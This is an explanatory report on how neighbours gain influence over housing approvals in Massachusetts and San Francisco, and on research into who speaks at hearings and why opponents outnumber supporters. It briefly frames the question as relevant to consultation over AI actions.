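# Neighbourhood participation in housing approval, and whether consultation over AI actions would be captured in the same way

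## What say do neighbours have over new housing, and how did they get it?

In most of the United States, anyone who wants to build housing needs permission from a city or town. People who live nearby often have a legal right to hear of the proposal in advance, to comment on it at a public meeting, or to challenge the approval afterwards. Legal rights to notice, comment or appeal are called participation rights. Supporters see them as local democracy and as a defence against developers and city halls. Critics think a small group of existing residents uses them to keep other people out. They call this capture, meaning that one group's preferences steer a process meant for a wider public. The dispute matters for rents, and for anyone designing a right to be consulted over the actions of AI systems, who would have to decide whom to notify and how much power to give to those who reply.

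### Two routes to permission

Zoning is local law that divides land into districts and limits what an owner may build in each one by use, height, distance from the street and parking. If a project fits the rules, the owner may be entitled to by-right approval, which means that officials check the plans against written standards and must approve them if they comply, without a hearing or a vote. In Massachusetts, *Mass. General Laws c.40A § 1A* defines by-right development as development that can proceed without a special permit, variance, zoning amendment, waiver or any other approval that depends on an official's discretion.

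Those approvals belong to the other route, discretionary review, in which officials may refuse or change a project case by case, usually after a public hearing, an advertised session at which a board takes comments before it votes. A special permit covers a use that the zoning allows in a district only if a board agrees. A variance is permission to break a particular rule on a particular lot. Planners call these land-use approvals entitlements, as distinct from the building permit that follows, but the term is loose. Massachusetts added "other entitlement" to its Zoning Act in July 2026 without defining it, according to the law firm Mead, Talerman & Costa's advisory to town officials, *An Act Making Appropriations for FY2027 (H. 5555) Zoning Act Amendments* (2026). An appeal is a request for a court or a higher board to overturn the decision.

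### Twelve apartments in a Massachusetts town

A developer who owns a large lot near the centre of a Massachusetts town might want to put up a building with twelve apartments. In this example, the district allows apartment buildings only by special permit, which a five-member planning board grants or refuses. The developer files an application with the town clerk. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 9*, the state statute on special permits, then gives the board sixty-five days to hold a public hearing.

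Until recently, neighbours who learned of a project could try to change the zoning that applied to it. Registered voters can propose a zoning amendment, and a project that still had no permit when the town first advertised the amendment risked having to follow the new rule. Since July 2026, according to Mead, Talerman & Costa, a project is protected if its application was filed before the town first advertised the amendment.

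The town must then give notice of the hearing. *Mass. General Laws c.40A § 11* requires it to publish the notice in a local newspaper once in each of two successive weeks, starting at least fourteen days before the hearing, and to post it in the town hall for the same fortnight. The town must also write to the "parties in interest", who are the owners of land next to the site (the abutters), the owners directly across the street, the abutters to the abutters if they lie within 300 feet of the site's boundary, and the planning boards of the town and of every town that borders it. The assessors take the owners' names from the property-tax list, so a landlord two doors away who lives in Florida gets a letter, while the landlord's tenants have to find the notice in the newspaper or the town hall. People who might one day live in the twelve apartments don't get a letter either.

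The town may now send these notices electronically, though Mead, Talerman & Costa note that the assessors' lists do not routinely include e-mail addresses. If there was a fault in the publication, mailing or posting of a notice, a neighbour can challenge the town's decision on that ground within ninety days of its filing.

At the hearing, the developer presents the plans and the neighbours respond. If a neighbour disputes the traffic count, the board may ask for a new study and postpone the matter to the next month. The process chart in the Town of Webster's *Special Permits* shows that a hearing may run over several meetings, and that the board's ninety days to decide start only when the hearing closes. Every postponement therefore delays the deadline. Abutters get a letter only before the first session, according to the Town of North Reading's *How often will an abutter get a certified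 mail notification*. Anyone who misses that session has to ask the planning department for the next date, which favours people with the time to keep track.

Then the board votes. Four of the five members must agree, so opponents need to win over only two. A simple majority is enough if the building is within half a mile of a rail, subway, ferry or bus station and at least a tenth of the homes are affordable to lower-income households, which here would mean two of the twelve. If the board fails to act within the ninety days, the project counts as approved. The developer can agree in writing to extend the deadline, and one who needs four votes may find it awkward to refuse. The board may also attach conditions, such as a row of trees, more parking, or ten apartments instead of twelve.

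If the building is also four feet taller than the district allows, the developer needs a variance too, which can mean a second hearing before a different board. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 15* again requires four votes out of five, or all three on a board of three. The legal test became easier in July 2026. Before then, the applicant had to show that something about the soil, shape or topography of the site made the rule a hardship. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Mass. General Laws c.40A § 10*, the applicant now has to show that strict enforcement would cause "a practical difficulty", and the board must weigh the benefits, including the public interest in producing housing, against the harm to the neighbourhood.

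Even if the developer gets every approval it wants, opponents have twenty days from the filing of the decision to go to court. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 17* lets any "person aggrieved" sue, even one who took no part in the hearing, but a neighbour must plausibly show a measurable injury different from what other people suffer. In an opinion published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the state's Appeals Court presumed that direct abutters, and an abutter to an abutter within 300 feet, had standing to sue. The court was applying the statute as it stood before amendments in 2024, so the case does not settle how much of the presumption survives them.

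An appeal suspends a variance until the court resolves the case. A developer can still build under a special permit during an appeal, but a judge may later order the work undone, and a lender may be unwilling to share that risk. Banker & Tradesman's *Courts Force Abutters to Take Appeal Bond Seriously* describes a 56-home project in Salisbury, Massachusetts, that abutters challenged after it won its permit in 2021. The developer put the cost of the appeal at $250,000, counting higher construction costs, consultants, higher interest rates and lawyers.

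The state has tried to shift some of this cost onto the people who appeal. A judge may require them to post a bond, which they could lose if the appeal fails. An amendment raised the maximum bond from $50,000 to $250,000 and let judges require one even when the appeal is not in bad faith, according to the National Law Review. The judge must still consider the merits of the case and what each side can afford.

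### San Francisco's second look

In the Massachusetts example, the neighbours get a hearing because the project needs a board's permission. In San Francisco, a resident could demand a hearing even on a project that already met the code. The city calls this Discretionary Review, capitalised here to distinguish it from the general term.

The San Francisco Planning Department's *Discretionary Review* explains that the city's Planning Commission has discretion over every project application but normally leaves the decision to the department's staff, who approve whatever meets the minimum standards. Once the staff find a project approvable, the department mails a notice to owners and residents, including tenants, within 150 feet and to registered neighbourhood organisations. It then holds the application for thirty days under Section 311 of the San Francisco Planning Code. If any concerned party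 files a request and pays the fee in that time, the staff can no longer approve the project, and it goes to the commission, typically within twelve weeks.

KALW's *Did you know that you have the power to hit the pause* describes a beer garden whose owner filed such a request against a five-storey building across the street. The manager feared losing the sunshine, which helped sell drinks.

The formal rules favour the builder. The person who files must show "exceptional and extraordinary circumstances". Under the San Francisco Planning Commission's *Hearing Procedures (CPC)*, an archived set of rules, the commission must vote to "take" the review before it can change or refuse the project, and if that motion fails the project goes ahead as proposed. But the filing itself causes the delay, so even a hopeless request delays the applicant by weeks. The building permit could then be appealed as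 well. Some projects also needed a conditional use authorisation, which is similar to the special permit. According to the City and County of San Francisco's *Mayor Breed's Housing Constraints Legislation Removes Barriers New Housing Approved Board*, this could add six to nine months to housing that already complied with zoning.

Most of this no longer describes new housing in San Francisco. A city ordinance that took effect in January 2024 ended the Section 311 notice for new buildings that add at least one home, except in certain districts, chiefly those the city labels Priority Equity Geographies. State law has reduced neighbours' say further. In the memorandum *Senate Bill 423 (Wiener)*, deputy city attorneys Yang and Pearson (2023) advised that the city would have to give by-right approval to most projects of two to ten homes that meet objective written standards, and to larger ones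 if a tenth of the homes are affordable. The city cannot use its discretionary power over these projects or require environmental review, and a companion law removes the appeal against the building permit. The wider rule began to bind the city at the end of June 2024, Dineen (2024) reported in *S.F. becomes first California city to miss its housing goals*.

San Francisco would decide within ninety days on the twelve-unit building, with two affordable apartments and a suitable site. In poorer parts of the city, the law still requires a public meeting before the developer applies, where people may comment, but the meeting gives them no power to stop the project. A project does not qualify for the ninety-day decision if it would demolish homes that tenants have occupied in the past ten years. Discretionary Review remains available for projects outside the streamlined routes.

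Waldron (2026) reported in *Things are getting boring at the Planning Commission. Is it state law?* that by July 2026 the commission had cancelled seven of its weekly meetings in three months. Not all of the cancellations are due to state law, because many developments have permits but no financing.

### Where the rights came from

Much of neighbours' formal say over new housing came from a reaction to how American cities rebuilt after the Second World War. Under urban renewal, cities used federal money to clear whole districts for redevelopment, and many residents lost their homes. Local politics at the time favoured growth and developers. *Who Participates in Local Government?*, a study by Einstein, Palmer and Glick of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston, describes neighbourhood participation as one of the institutions that local governments set up in response,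 to restrain developers and strengthen neighbourhood and environmental interests.

The federal government also promoted neighbourhood participation. President Lyndon Johnson's Community Action Program, part of the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, gave neighbourhoods a formal role in allocating federal urban spending, and President Jimmy Carter later made neighbourhoods central to federal housing programmes. Many scholars expected such institutions to give a voice to groups overlooked in ordinary politics.

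San Francisco only partly fits this history. The San Francisco Planning Department traces Discretionary Review to a 1954 opinion in which the city attorney told the commission to use the power "with the utmost restraint". Section 311, which requires mailed notice, dates from 1996. The reaction against urban renewal probably does more to explain why cities widened and kept such powers than how each one began.

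### From a right to speak to an effective veto

None of these rights allows a neighbour to refuse a building, but neighbours can acquire an effective veto, the power to stop or shrink a project through delay, cost or pressure. In the twelve-apartment example, using invented figures, the developer expects a profit of $500,000, and an appeal would cost it $200,000 even if it won. The neighbours offer to drop the appeal in return for a smaller building, which would cost the developer $150,000, so giving in is $50,000 cheaper than winning. If the appeal cost $600,000 instead, it would end the project even though the permit was valid. The strength of the neighbours' case hardly affects this calculation, provided the court does not dismiss the case early. The larger bond is meant to change the calculation by putting some of the neighbours' own money at stake.

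Neighbours can influence a project without suing. Einstein and colleagues note that hearings give neighbours a chance to extract concessions, sometimes directly from the developer. They also cite a finding that almost half of mayors rank neighbourhood meetings among their top two ways of learning what constituents think. An official who assumes that the people at a meeting represent the town will give their views more weight than the law requires.

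Whether this counts as capture is a further question. Einstein and colleagues contrast the view that the meetings are useful civic engagement, where competing interests can be reconciled, with the view that a small, unrepresentative group with strong opinions has taken them over. Anyone who holds the second view has to show three things.

1. The people who take part differ from the population whose views officials suppose they are hearing. This difference is the representation gap, and the Boston study found one.
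2. Their opinions differ from the public's. A room full of elderly homeowners does little harm if elderly homeowners want what everyone else wants. A good deal also hangs on whether "the public" means only incumbents, the people who already live or own property in the town, or includes those who would move there.
3. Decisions come out differently because of them. A board can listen to forty angry speakers and approve the building anyway. This is the hardest of the three to prove, since it requires some idea of what the board would have done in an empty room.

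## Who speaks at housing hearings, and what do they say?

Many towns record who spoke at a hearing, so researchers can check whether the speakers resemble the public and want the same things. Around Boston, the speakers differ from the public in both respects. The evidence from elsewhere is more mixed, and one popular summary of this research is stronger than the measurements support.

### Who spoke around Boston

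Massachusetts requires its public boards to keep detailed minutes, and most cities and towns in metropolitan Boston take this to include the name and address of everyone who speaks. Einstein and colleagues downloaded the 2015 to 2017 minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 of these places, not including Boston itself. They kept only the hearings on projects of more than one home, from a family adding a flat to its house to developments with hundreds of units, and listed the 3,123 people who spoke. They looked for these people in the state's voter file, which gives each registered voter's age, sex, party and voting record, and found 2,580.

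The speakers were 58.7 years old on average, compared with 50.9 for the other registered voters in the same towns. Women made up 43% of the speakers and 51% of the voters. The speakers had been registered at the same address for about 17 years, and the other voters for about 12. Democrats and Republicans spoke in proportion to their numbers. The gap was widest in voting, where speakers had voted in half of the elections between 2010 and 2016 and the other voters in 27%. Elected officials have a reason to listen to people who vote that often, whether or not they are typical of the town's voters.

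The voter file leaves out non-citizens, people who never registered, and anyone who would have to move to the town to live in the new building. Registered voters are probably older and more settled than residents as a whole, so the gap between speakers and residents is likely wider than these figures suggest.

### Who spoke in California

The Boston pattern could be specific to New England, with its small towns and tradition of town meetings. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, tested it on a much larger scale, in 115 California cities that hold about half of the state's population. They used speech-recognition software and a language model to transcribe over 25,000 city council meetings from 2015 to 2024 and identify the speakers' names. They matched roughly 70% of the names to voter records. Their comparison uses 107,788 speaker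 records from 2018 onwards, which cover 85,839 different people.

California's speakers were also older than other registered voters (52.6 years against 48.1) and less likely to be women (48% against 53%). Unlike the Boston speakers, they leaned towards one party, the Democrats (54% against 48%). They were slightly more likely to own their homes (74% against 70%). The widest gap was in race, with 62% of speakers being white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46% of other voters.

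Martin and Venugopal compare that 16-point gap with two others. White people's share of 2022 voters was 7 points higher than their share of voting-age citizens. Among Democrats, the gap between campaign donors and non-donors is 19 points. In racial make-up, people who speak at council meetings therefore look more like campaign donors than like voters. The 16-point figure may be a little too high, because the matching worked least well for names of African origin. But the gaps in age, sex and race appeared in nearly every city, so a few unusual places can't account for them.

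About 27% of the speakers spoke at more than one meeting, and they made 62% of all appearances. Half of them spoke at six or more meetings. Around Boston, where the data covered only housing hearings over three years, a smaller share of speakers, 17%, spoke more than once.

Council meetings cover everything from budgets to policing, so most of the California speakers had not come to talk about housing. Martin and Venugopal report that participation "surges" when land use and zoning are on the agenda. No other topic drew as many people, but the effect is modest. They estimate that a meeting devoted wholly to land use would attract about five more speakers than one devoted wholly to infrastructure, and the average meeting has about 17 speakers from the public. Speakers at land-use meetings were not measurably older, whiter or more likely to own their homes than speakers at other meetings.

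Sahn's dissertation, *Local Government Institutions and Housing Politics in the United States*, found that commenters at San Francisco's Planning Commission were unrepresentative in age, race and home ownership.

### Are they "older, wealthier homeowners"?

People who write about this research often describe the speakers as older, wealthier homeowners. Brasuell (2018), in *Study*, a news item about the Boston findings, called them "older, more affluent, white homeowners". Lemar (2024), in *Doing Public Participation Better*, a guide for planners from the American Planning Association, cited the Boston paper and described participants as "well-off, older homeowners". There is good evidence that speakers are older and more likely to own their homes, though the size of the homeownership gap varies a great deal. The Boston paper has no data on income, so it cannot support "wealthier" or "well-off".

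The voter file does not show who owns a home, so Einstein and colleagues checked property deeds for all 85 people who had spoken at the boards' meetings in one town, Arlington. They found that 78% were owners, compared with 61% of people in the town. With only 85 people, chance alone could move the 78% by about nine points in either direction. Arlington's owners probably did speak more than its renters, but the 17-point gap is imprecise and may not hold in the other 96 places.

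Later work on the same region provides stronger evidence. *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) matched 798 people who spoke at online housing meetings in 2020 to property records as well as the voter file. The meetings took place in 76 of the same cities and towns. Homeowners' share of the speakers was 25 percentage points higher than their share of voters.

In *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, Yoder (2020) did something similar for the city councils of Palo Alto, California, and Dallas and Houston, Texas, using over 7,000 public comments. The results for Houston resembled those for Dallas.

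| Meetings | Speakers compared with | Gap in home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Housing boards in 76 Boston-area towns, online, 2020 | Registered voters | 25 points |
| Palo Alto city council, 2002–2010 | People who did not speak | 20 points (62% against 42%) |
| Arlington housing boards, 2015–2017 | The town's population | 17 points (78% against 61%) |
| Dallas city council, 2000–2018 | People who did not speak | 10 points (49% against 39%) |
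| 115 California city councils, 2018–2024 | Other registered voters | 4 points (74% against 70%) |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of comparison group. About 55% of California households own their homes, but 70% of the voters in the California comparison did, partly because the property records covered smaller cities better than large ones. Speakers who differ only slightly from those voters would differ more from the state's population.

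The subject of the meeting probably also affects who speaks. Yoder found that homeowners tended to speak about development, traffic and historic preservation, and renters about policing and community programmes. Land use dominated local debate in Palo Alto, while the Dallas and Houston councils dealt with a wider range of business. A hearing only about housing should therefore attract more homeowners than an ordinary council meeting, which fits the large gaps around Boston. The California agenda estimates do not support this idea, but they cover everyone who spoke at a meeting, including people who came about something else.

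None of these studies measured the income or wealth of individual speakers, so the closest evidence is indirect. Martin and Venugopal found more speakers per head in cities with higher incomes, though education was an even stronger predictor than income. But this compares cities, and the people who speak in a rich city may not be its rich residents. Yoder found that speakers in Palo Alto and Dallas were more likely than other people to have given money to political campaigns. National surveys also show that owners are more likely than renters to be in the top third of incomes.

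In one anecdote, a man in Foxborough, Massachusetts, felt that nobody had properly addressed the impact of cars and children on the area, and commissioned his own traffic study. Einstein and colleagues note that such studies typically cost thousands of dollars. Other speakers introduced themselves as lawyers, architects or engineers.

Speakers are probably better off than average, and almost anyone who owns a house near Boston has some wealth. But a retired owner can have an expensive house and a small pension, so it matters whether "wealthier" refers to assets or income.

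Ownership may also matter separately from wealth. Yoder followed people over time and found that they became more likely to speak after they bought a home. Among people in Palo Alto who spoke at some point, the chance of speaking in a given year nearly doubled after a purchase. But a rise in income could have prompted both the purchase and the interest in politics. Yoder separately compared voting among people who bought similarly priced homes at different times, and found that buying a home was still associated with higher turnout in local elections.

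The evidence that speakers are disproportionately white and male is stronger than the evidence that they are disproportionately wealthy. However, Martin and Venugopal wrongly credit the 2019 Boston paper with showing that speakers were whiter than the public, although it had no data on race.

### What the speakers said

Around Boston, 63% of the comments opposed the proposed housing, 14.6% supported it and the rest were neutral. The coders counted a comment as opposed if they detected any hint of opposition, so someone who said "I'm worried about traffic" counted as an opponent even if a new crossing would have satisfied them. They counted a neutrally worded question about wildlife as neutral, though Einstein and colleagues suspect that many of the people who asked such questions were sceptics. These two kinds of error bias the count in opposite directions, and correcting either one seems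 unlikely to close the gap between opposing and supporting comments, which is about four to one.

The 63% is a share of comments, though, rather than of people, and those who spoke at several meetings were more likely to be opponents. It also covers only projects that needed some exemption from the zoning code. By-right housing never reached these boards, and neighbours might have minded it less. The figure therefore describes the comments boards heard on these projects, not neighbours' views of new housing in general.

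Traffic was the most common objection, raised in 23% of opposing comments. The next most common were the environment (19%), flooding and safety (15% each), density and the building's appearance (12% each), water and septic systems (11%), and neighbourhood character and parking (10% each). Some minutes recorded only whether a person was for or against, so the true shares are probably higher. Supporters talked most about the building's appearance, density and affordability. Only 3% of opposing comments mentioned affordability.

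Many of the objections were specific. A woman in Newburyport said that Boyd Drive already flooded and that nobody had assessed the effect on existing homes. An engineer in Andover reviewed a developer's traffic counts and stormwater analysis and rejected the counts. Other speakers named the zoning rules they thought a project broke.

"Neighbourhood character" is harder to interpret, because some activists hear it as a polite way to object to poorer or non-white newcomers. A man in Beverly, where 83% of residents are white, complained that the town was "going to look like Chelsea", a city six towns away where 62% are Latino. He also asked whether there was a rule to keep out Section 8 tenants, whose rent the federal government subsidises. Einstein and colleagues found a few comments of this kind, but most speakers who mentioned character said nothing explicit about race.

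Among those who spoke at the Boston hearings, older people were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project. A more representative mix of ages would probably have left the hearings just as hostile, so the lack of supporters needs another explanation. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, but only 19% of them spoke in support. Home ownership, which the analysis did not include, may matter more than age or party. At the 2020 online meetings, owners were less likely than renters to speak in favour, although Einstein and colleagues found that support did not exceed 21% in any group they examined by ownership, race, sex or party.

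Comments to California's councils raised similar arguments but leaned slightly towards development. Opponents mentioned traffic and crime about twice as often as supporters did, supporters talked more about affordability, and both mentioned parking equally often. Martin and Venugopal had a language model score 96,604 land-use comments from −1 (clearly against development) to 1 (clearly for it). The average was 0.14, and strongly favourable comments outnumbered strongly hostile ones by almost two to one.

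This seems to contradict the Boston result only weakly, because the California count treats developers, applicants and their representatives as members of the public, and they naturally speak for their own projects. Martin and Venugopal warn that the average probably overstates support among ordinary residents. It is unclear by how much, and until someone separates out the developers, the California figures can't show whether the residents who spoke were for or against the projects.

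### Hearings compared with a referendum

This doesn't show that the speakers' opinions differ from the public's, since most residents might have opposed the same buildings. To measure public opinion, Einstein and colleagues used a 2010 statewide referendum in Massachusetts on whether to repeal Chapter 40B, a law that lets developers bypass local zoning in towns where less than 10% of the housing is affordable. To qualify, a developer must keep at least 20 to 25% of the new homes affordable for the long term. In the towns they studied, 56% of voters chose to keep the law, and a majority did so in 61 of the 96 towns with results. Yet only about 15% of the comments at hearings supported the project under discussion.

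The pattern held in liberal places. In Cambridge, 80% of voters backed the law, but only 40% of the comments at hearings were favourable. The researchers compared votes and comments in the 70 towns with at least ten comments, and none of these towns had a majority of supportive comments. They regard the comparison as a hard test of their argument, because earlier research suggests that people like affordable housing less than ordinary housing. If so, the referendum should understate support for building in general.

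The comparison shows that an official who judged the town's attitude to housing policy by its hearings would get it badly wrong. It doesn't show how much of the 40-point gap arises because the speakers were unrepresentative, since voters were considering a statewide law and speakers were considering a building near them. The same person can vote for affordable housing in November and oppose twelve apartments next door in March without having changed their mind. Einstein and colleagues expect this, and argue that people who favour housing in the abstract will tend to oppose particular projects near them.

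Suppose 56% of a town's residents support the law, but only 35% (an invented figure) would support a given building if a pollster asked everyone about it. If 15% of speakers at the hearing support the building, 21 points of the gap between 56% and 15% come from the change of question, and the other 20 from who turned up. If the poll instead found 15% support, the hearing would have matched the town's opinion. The referendum can't distinguish between these cases, but a poll of a random sample of residents about the same projects could.

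The comparison also has smaller problems. The vote took place more than four years before the earliest hearing. Voters had to choose a side, while nearly a quarter of the comments were neutral, but excluding those comments raises the supportive share only to 19%. In towns that already had enough affordable housing, people could vote to keep the law knowing that it would not override their own town's zoning.

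### A hearing where supporters came

Austin, Texas, offers a rough check because in 2023 it held hearings on a general rule instead of a single building. The proposal, HOME (Home Options for Middle-income Empowerment), would allow up to three homes on every single-family lot in the city. Austin notified more people than just abutters, spending about $315,000 to send 750,000 notices, according to Community Impact's *Austin council OKs phase 1 of HOME plan* (2023).

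At the first hearing, on 26 October, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, Community Impact reported. The Austin Chronicle's *Young Parents, UT Students Support Zoning Changes at Historic Meeting* (2023) reported almost 400 speakers and described the split as generational. Many supporters were students, renters or recent home buyers, while many opponents were older or had owned their homes for years. One supporter, Kristina Pollard, worked long hours in child care and restaurants to stay in Austin and said that other service workers were having to leave. Susan Spataro objected that the plan valued newcomers over existing residents.

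A hearing can attract a crowd that favours housing, at least when the question is a citywide rule and the city tells everyone about it. But this did not happen every time, even in Austin. Six weeks later, 519 people signed up for the final hearing, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council to vote on HOME initiative* reports that 189 were in favour, 311 against and 19 neutral. Opponents made up 60%, almost the same share as around Boston, but supporters made up 36%, more than twice the share there.

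Public comment at that last meeting took over eleven hours, and more than half of the speakers opposed the plan, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council approves phase one of HOME initiative*. The council still passed it by nine votes to two, the City of Austin announced.

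## Why do opponents turn up more than supporters?

The usual explanation is that a new building harms a few neighbours a lot and benefits many other people a little, so the neighbours have more reason to attend a hearing. Political scientists call this concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Einstein and colleagues expected opponents to dominate the Boston hearings for this reason, and they did. But the argument explains who attends better than it explains why neighbours object. The best-known explanation for their objections is house prices, but that can't be the only reason, because renters object too.

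### When is a hearing worth an evening?

The argument amounts to a rule. A person attends if:

chance of changing the outcome × stake > cost of attending

A person's stake is how much better or worse off the project would leave them. The cost of attending includes the babysitter, the bus fare and the value of the evening.

Suppose a developer proposes an apartment building in a city. Forty adjacent households each expect to lose $5,000 from lost light and a lower sale price. Another 200 households further away each expect to lose $500, mostly from traffic. The city's 50,000 renters each gain $10 because the extra homes lower rents very slightly. Anyone who attends the hearing has a 5% chance of swaying the result, and giving up the evening costs them $60. These figures are invented.

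| Group | Stake each | Total for the group | 5% of the stake | Worth $60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 adjacent households | −$5,000 | −$200,000 | $250 | Yes |
| 200 households further off | −$500 | −$100,000 | $25 | No |
| 50,000 renters | +$10 | +$500,000 | $0.50 | No |

Only the forty opponents attend, so the board hears no support for a building whose total gains ($500,000) exceed its total losses ($300,000). A renter would stay at home even if attending were certain to decide the outcome, because the renter would gain only $10 from the building and the evening costs $60.

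The 5% is probably too high for a household that knows its thirty-nine neighbours are going. It might reasonably stay home, and it should if its own chance of making a difference is below 1.2%. But hearings are small, and one speaker can matter far more than one voter in an election. A Milwaukee alderman told Einstein and colleagues that it sometimes "only takes one voice" to influence a project.

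Psychologists have found that people react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, which also makes opponents more likely to turn up. The only supporter with a large stake is the developer, who does attend. Einstein and colleagues note that the developer is often the only person speaking in favour, and is badly placed to argue that the building serves the public.

The rule may also explain why supporters outnumbered opponents at Austin's first hearing on its HOME plan. A renter stands to gain more from a change to every single-family lot in the city than from a single building, and the drawbacks don't all fall on the same forty households.

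### The people who would live there

The example leaves out the people with the most to gain, who are the building's future residents. Suppose the building has twelve apartments, and each household that moves in will be $3,000 better off than it would be elsewhere (another invented figure). At these odds, an evening is worthwhile for anyone with more than $1,200 at stake, so all twelve households should attend.

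The people who would live in the new homes don't turn up, because nobody yet knows who they are. If 1,000 households are looking for a home of this kind, each has a 1.2% chance of getting one of the twelve. That chance is worth $36 to a household, so a 5% chance of securing it is worth $1.80.

Many of the households that would move into a new project live in another town. They get no letter about the project and can't vote where it would be built, so local officials have little reason to seek their support. Einstein and colleagues point out that nearly everyone who bears the costs already lives in the town. Opponents are therefore more likely to know about a project, and the officials they speak to answer to them.

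### Do homeowners turn up to protect their house prices?

The economist William Fischel's *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) is the most influential account of what neighbours think they will lose. A house is usually its owner's largest asset, which ties much of the owner's wealth to a single property. Shareholders can limit their risk by investing in many companies, but a homeowner can't sell a twentieth of the house and buy a twentieth of another one across the state.

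This makes owners wary even of buildings that might do them no harm. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise or lower the value of the house next door by $30,000. On average the owner loses nothing, but a cautious owner would still rather avoid the risk. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the legal scholar Christopher Elmendorf said that, in Fischel's view, owners act to protect the value of their homes or to avoid uncertainty about it.

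If Fischel is right, buying a home should make a person more active in local politics, and the increase should be larger when housing is at issue. Yoder found that people became more likely to speak at council meetings after buying a home, which fits the first prediction. New owners also became more likely to give money to candidates.

Hall and Yoder (2019), in *Does Homeownership Influence Political Behavior?*, tested both predictions on voting. They linked property deeds to the voting records of more than 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina, and checked whether turnout rose more among people after they bought a home than among people who hadn't bought one. Buyers may differ from everyone else, for instance because they are getting richer, so Hall and Yoder also compared them only with similar people. One version used people who later bought a home at a similar price, and another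 used people who had exactly the same turnout record in the previous four local elections.

Buying a home made people 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points more likely to vote in Ohio's local general elections, where turnout was about 27%. The range reflects different versions of the estimate. The increase was nearly 4 points larger, or roughly double, when a zoning question was on the ballot. It was also more than twice as large among buyers of the most expensive tenth of homes as among buyers of the cheapest tenth. Fischel would predict both results. However, only 1.2% of voters in the three elections concerned had a zoning question on their ballot, and places that vote on zoning may be unusual in other ways.

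Some of Hall and Yoder's other results fit the theory less well. Owners with a mortgage have borrowed to invest, so they should be keener to protect their investment, but their turnout rose no more than that of owners without one. Buying a home also raised turnout in national elections, by 4 to 8 points, although presidents and senators have little say over what gets built next door. Hall and Yoder suggest that people who start voting locally get into the habit. People also tend to buy homes around the time they marry, have children or change jobs, and the local increase was larger for buyers of single-family houses (5.6 points) than for buyers of condominiums and duplexes (2.2 points). The increase probably comes partly from owners protecting an investment and partly from people settling down.

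Gibson and Kim (2018), in *Home Ownership and Political Participation*, found no effect of home ownership on voting in New Zealand. They used a survey that followed the same people across general elections between 1996 and 2011 and checked official records to see who had voted. Owners were 5.7 percentage points more likely to vote than otherwise similar renters. But among people who switched between renting and owning, the difference was close to zero (−0.3 points). Gibson and Kim concluded that whatever makes people more likely to buy a home also makes them more likely to vote.

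This is a good objection to studies that compare owners with renters at a single moment. It is weaker against Yoder and against Hall and Yoder, who also followed individuals over time. The New Zealand estimate is also imprecise. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −7 and +6 points, a range that includes all the Ohio estimates. In addition, 88% of the people in the survey voted anyway, in national elections that had little to do with nearby building.

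Gibson and Kim also cite an experiment in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that is harder to dismiss because it chose people at random, which guards against hidden differences better than any before-and-after comparison. The organisers subsidised the chosen people's saving for a home. Four years later, home ownership was about a quarter higher in this group than in the comparison group, and owning a home seemed to make people less politically involved. However, the experiment measured political involvement in general, and of these studies, only Yoder's counts people speaking at meetings. On balance, the American evidence supports the view that owning a home affects local participation, with some doubt about how much.

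None of this shows which side the new owners take. *Where Self-interest trumps ideology* (Marble and Nall, 2021) offers indirect evidence from two survey experiments. Liberal homeowners were barely more likely than conservative ones to support dense housing. Messages that appealed to owners' self-interest reduced support further, and messages about the benefits to low- and middle-income families did little to restore it.

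### Would a more representative audience be friendlier?

If older men filled the Boston hearings and older men disliked new housing, a town could correct the imbalance by inviting other people. Einstein and colleagues tested for this pattern with two sets of regressions, which estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. One set predicted which of about 1.5 million registered voters would speak. The other predicted which side each comment would take.

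Age and sex predicted who spoke at the hearings, but neither significantly predicted outright opposition to housing. Women were, however, less likely than men to speak in favour. Party, repeat attendance and voting record did predict opposition. Regular voters were heavily over-represented at the hearings, but they were less likely to oppose housing than people who seldom voted.

A more representative audience might therefore not reduce opposition. Suppose a town raised women's share of speakers from 43% to 51%, their share of registered voters, and the new speakers commented like the women who already came. A rough calculation from the Boston figures suggests that the supportive share of comments would fall from 14.6% to about 14.4%. Inviting people who rarely vote might even add opponents.

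The attendance rule explains this result quite well. It sorts people by what they have at stake, and a woman of thirty who lives beside the site has much the same reason to come as a man of seventy who lives on the other side of it. If a town balances its speakers by age and sex, they will still mostly be people who live near the site.

The calculation assumes that people who were invited would have similar views to people who came unprompted. Someone from across town with little at stake may have quite different views, so a town that paid a random sample of residents to attend could get an audience more supportive of new housing. Simply making it easier to attend may not have the same effect.

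Renters look like more promising recruits, and Einstein and colleagues recommend doing more to tell them about nearby projects. The Boston regressions did not include home ownership, so they can't show how much this would help. How much it helps may depend on how expensive the city is.

### Renters who fear higher rents

Hankinson (2017), in *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?*, surveyed 3,019 people across the United States and found that 59% of renters and 28% of homeowners supported a 10% increase in their own town's housing. Respondents also chose between pairs of imaginary buildings that differed in height, distance from their home and other features. Homeowners' support for a building was about 10 points lower when it was an eighth of a mile away rather than two miles away, but renters as a whole didn't mind the closer building.

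Renters in the most expensive fifth of cities did object to nearby market-rate buildings, whose homes have no subsidy or price limit. Their support for such a building fell by 12 points when it was close to them. They had no similar objection to buildings with affordable homes, and the aversion to market-rate buildings appeared among renters who wanted prices in their city to fall, which suggests that they were worried about rent.

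Tenants can have reason to oppose new housing nearby. Hankinson describes a tenant in one of the last cheap neighbourhoods of an expensive city, where a developer proposes a new condominium. The tenant may accept that more homes hold rents down, but one building is too small to have much effect on rents across the city. Because of it, other developers may decide that the neighbourhood is a bargain, or the landlord may decide to renovate and find richer tenants. Like a homeowner, the tenant could be harmed soon, and by what happens in their own neighbourhood.

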